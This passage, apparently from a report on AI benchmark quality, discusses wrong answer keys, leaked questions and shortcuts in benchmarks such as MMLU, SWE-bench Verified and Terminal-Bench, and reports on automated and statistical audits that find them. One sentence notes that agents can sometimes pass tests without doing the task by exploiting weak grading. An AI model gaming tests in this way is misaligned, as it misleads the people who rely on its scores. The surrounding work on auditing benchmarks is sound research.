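| Wrong answer key or unfair test | Too low for a model that does the task correctly | Check each question and its tests |
| Leaked question | Too high for a model that saw it in training | Test what the model remembers, or use new questions |
| Shortcut | Too high for a model that relies on it | Remove part of the input, or change the cue |

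The faults can occur together. On SWE-bench Verified, unfair tests lowered the scores of agents that solved the problem in their own way, while leaked details helped other agents guess what the tests checked for. Correcting the tests would not fix the leaks, and many of the bad tests would remain even if the leaked problems were removed. An agent can also sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. This resembles a shortcut, but it exploits a weakness in the grading rather than a pattern in the data.

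Wrong answer keys can survive for a long time even in a famous benchmark. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, appeared in 2020, and a team that checked its questions in 2024 found errors in 6.49% of them. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a further check, in which they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from three companies and examined 69 disputed questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the keys were wrong and that the answer the models shared was right in 61 of the cases the researchers could settle. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions tested, which would matter little in a comparison of weak models but matters more when the best models are a point or two apart.

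### Automated audits

An automated auditor can check far more questions than people can. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the agent read the instructions, the answer key or tests, and any description of the computer environment. It then listed possible faults with its evidence and a suggested repair.

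The agent reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety (42.2%), where grading is often more complicated. The reliability of these numbers depends on the audit's precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults it reports).

| Audit | Sample used to check it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
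| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 56 major faults from 12 benchmarks | 73% |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 25 major faults from SWE-bench Verified | 92% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 89 tasks | 57.1% |

Counting partly correct reports raises the first two figures to 91% and 96%. The first sample had only 56 reports, so the true precision could easily be ten points higher or lower. For the 25 reports from SWE-bench Verified, the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts, which probably made it more accurate.

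The auditor flagged 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 that people repaired and 15 were false alarms (a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%). Buchanan and colleagues caution that this is not an independent test, because the auditor had helped to choose which tasks to repair. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report a more independent test of recall, in which their auditor found 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had identified without seeing the auditor's results.

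A statistical audit uses models' answers to find faulty questions without a close reading of each one. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong looked for questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong, then had a language model assess them before people did. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports a precision of 84% across nine benchmarks. Precision doesn't measure how many faults the method missed, such as a wrong answer key that matches most models' answers.

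### Whether AI auditors shorten the lag

AI auditors probably shorten the time it takes to find wrong answer keys and unfair tests, though the dates don't yet show this clearly. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath took about 18 months to find, longer than the median for the older benchmarks, and those in SWE-Bench Pro took about ten. But AI auditors have only recently become good enough for this work. When a new tool arrives, researchers apply it to benchmarks of every age at once, so the first delays they record mostly reflect how old the benchmarks were. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with SNLI and MultiNLI.

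Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that tools for finding errors are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% in a set of papers with one error each. Faults in a benchmark may be harder to find, particularly if they appear only when an agent runs the task.

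Regular checks would help as much as better tools. In October 2026 Elliot Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to help provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Benchmark makers can also run an auditor before release, when a fault is easy to fix and has not yet affected anyone's scores.

An auditor that reads one question at a time will usually miss shortcuts. Like the workers who checked SNLI's labels, it would find nothing wrong with most of the pairs. Koyejo and Truong's statistical method is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because an artifact makes questions easier and the models that use it will not get them wrong. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues mention SNLI as a case in which manual work was enough to find the problem, but their auditor examines individual tasks and looks for different problems.

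Brown and colleagues check for shortcuts automatically by training a model on a benchmark's questions without the pictures. The same method, applied to the hypotheses in SNLI, could have exposed that benchmark's flaw before release. Other audits change each question slightly and measure how the answers change. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn that small choices in the software for such audits can produce the conclusion without any sign of this in the published numbers. They demonstrated five kinds of failure in their own audit.

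Running a hypothesis-only baseline on the day MultiNLI was released would have exposed its annotation artifacts 11 months earlier, but it would not have revealed that models relied on word overlap. To discover that, someone had to think of the word-overlap rule and write sentences on which it failed.
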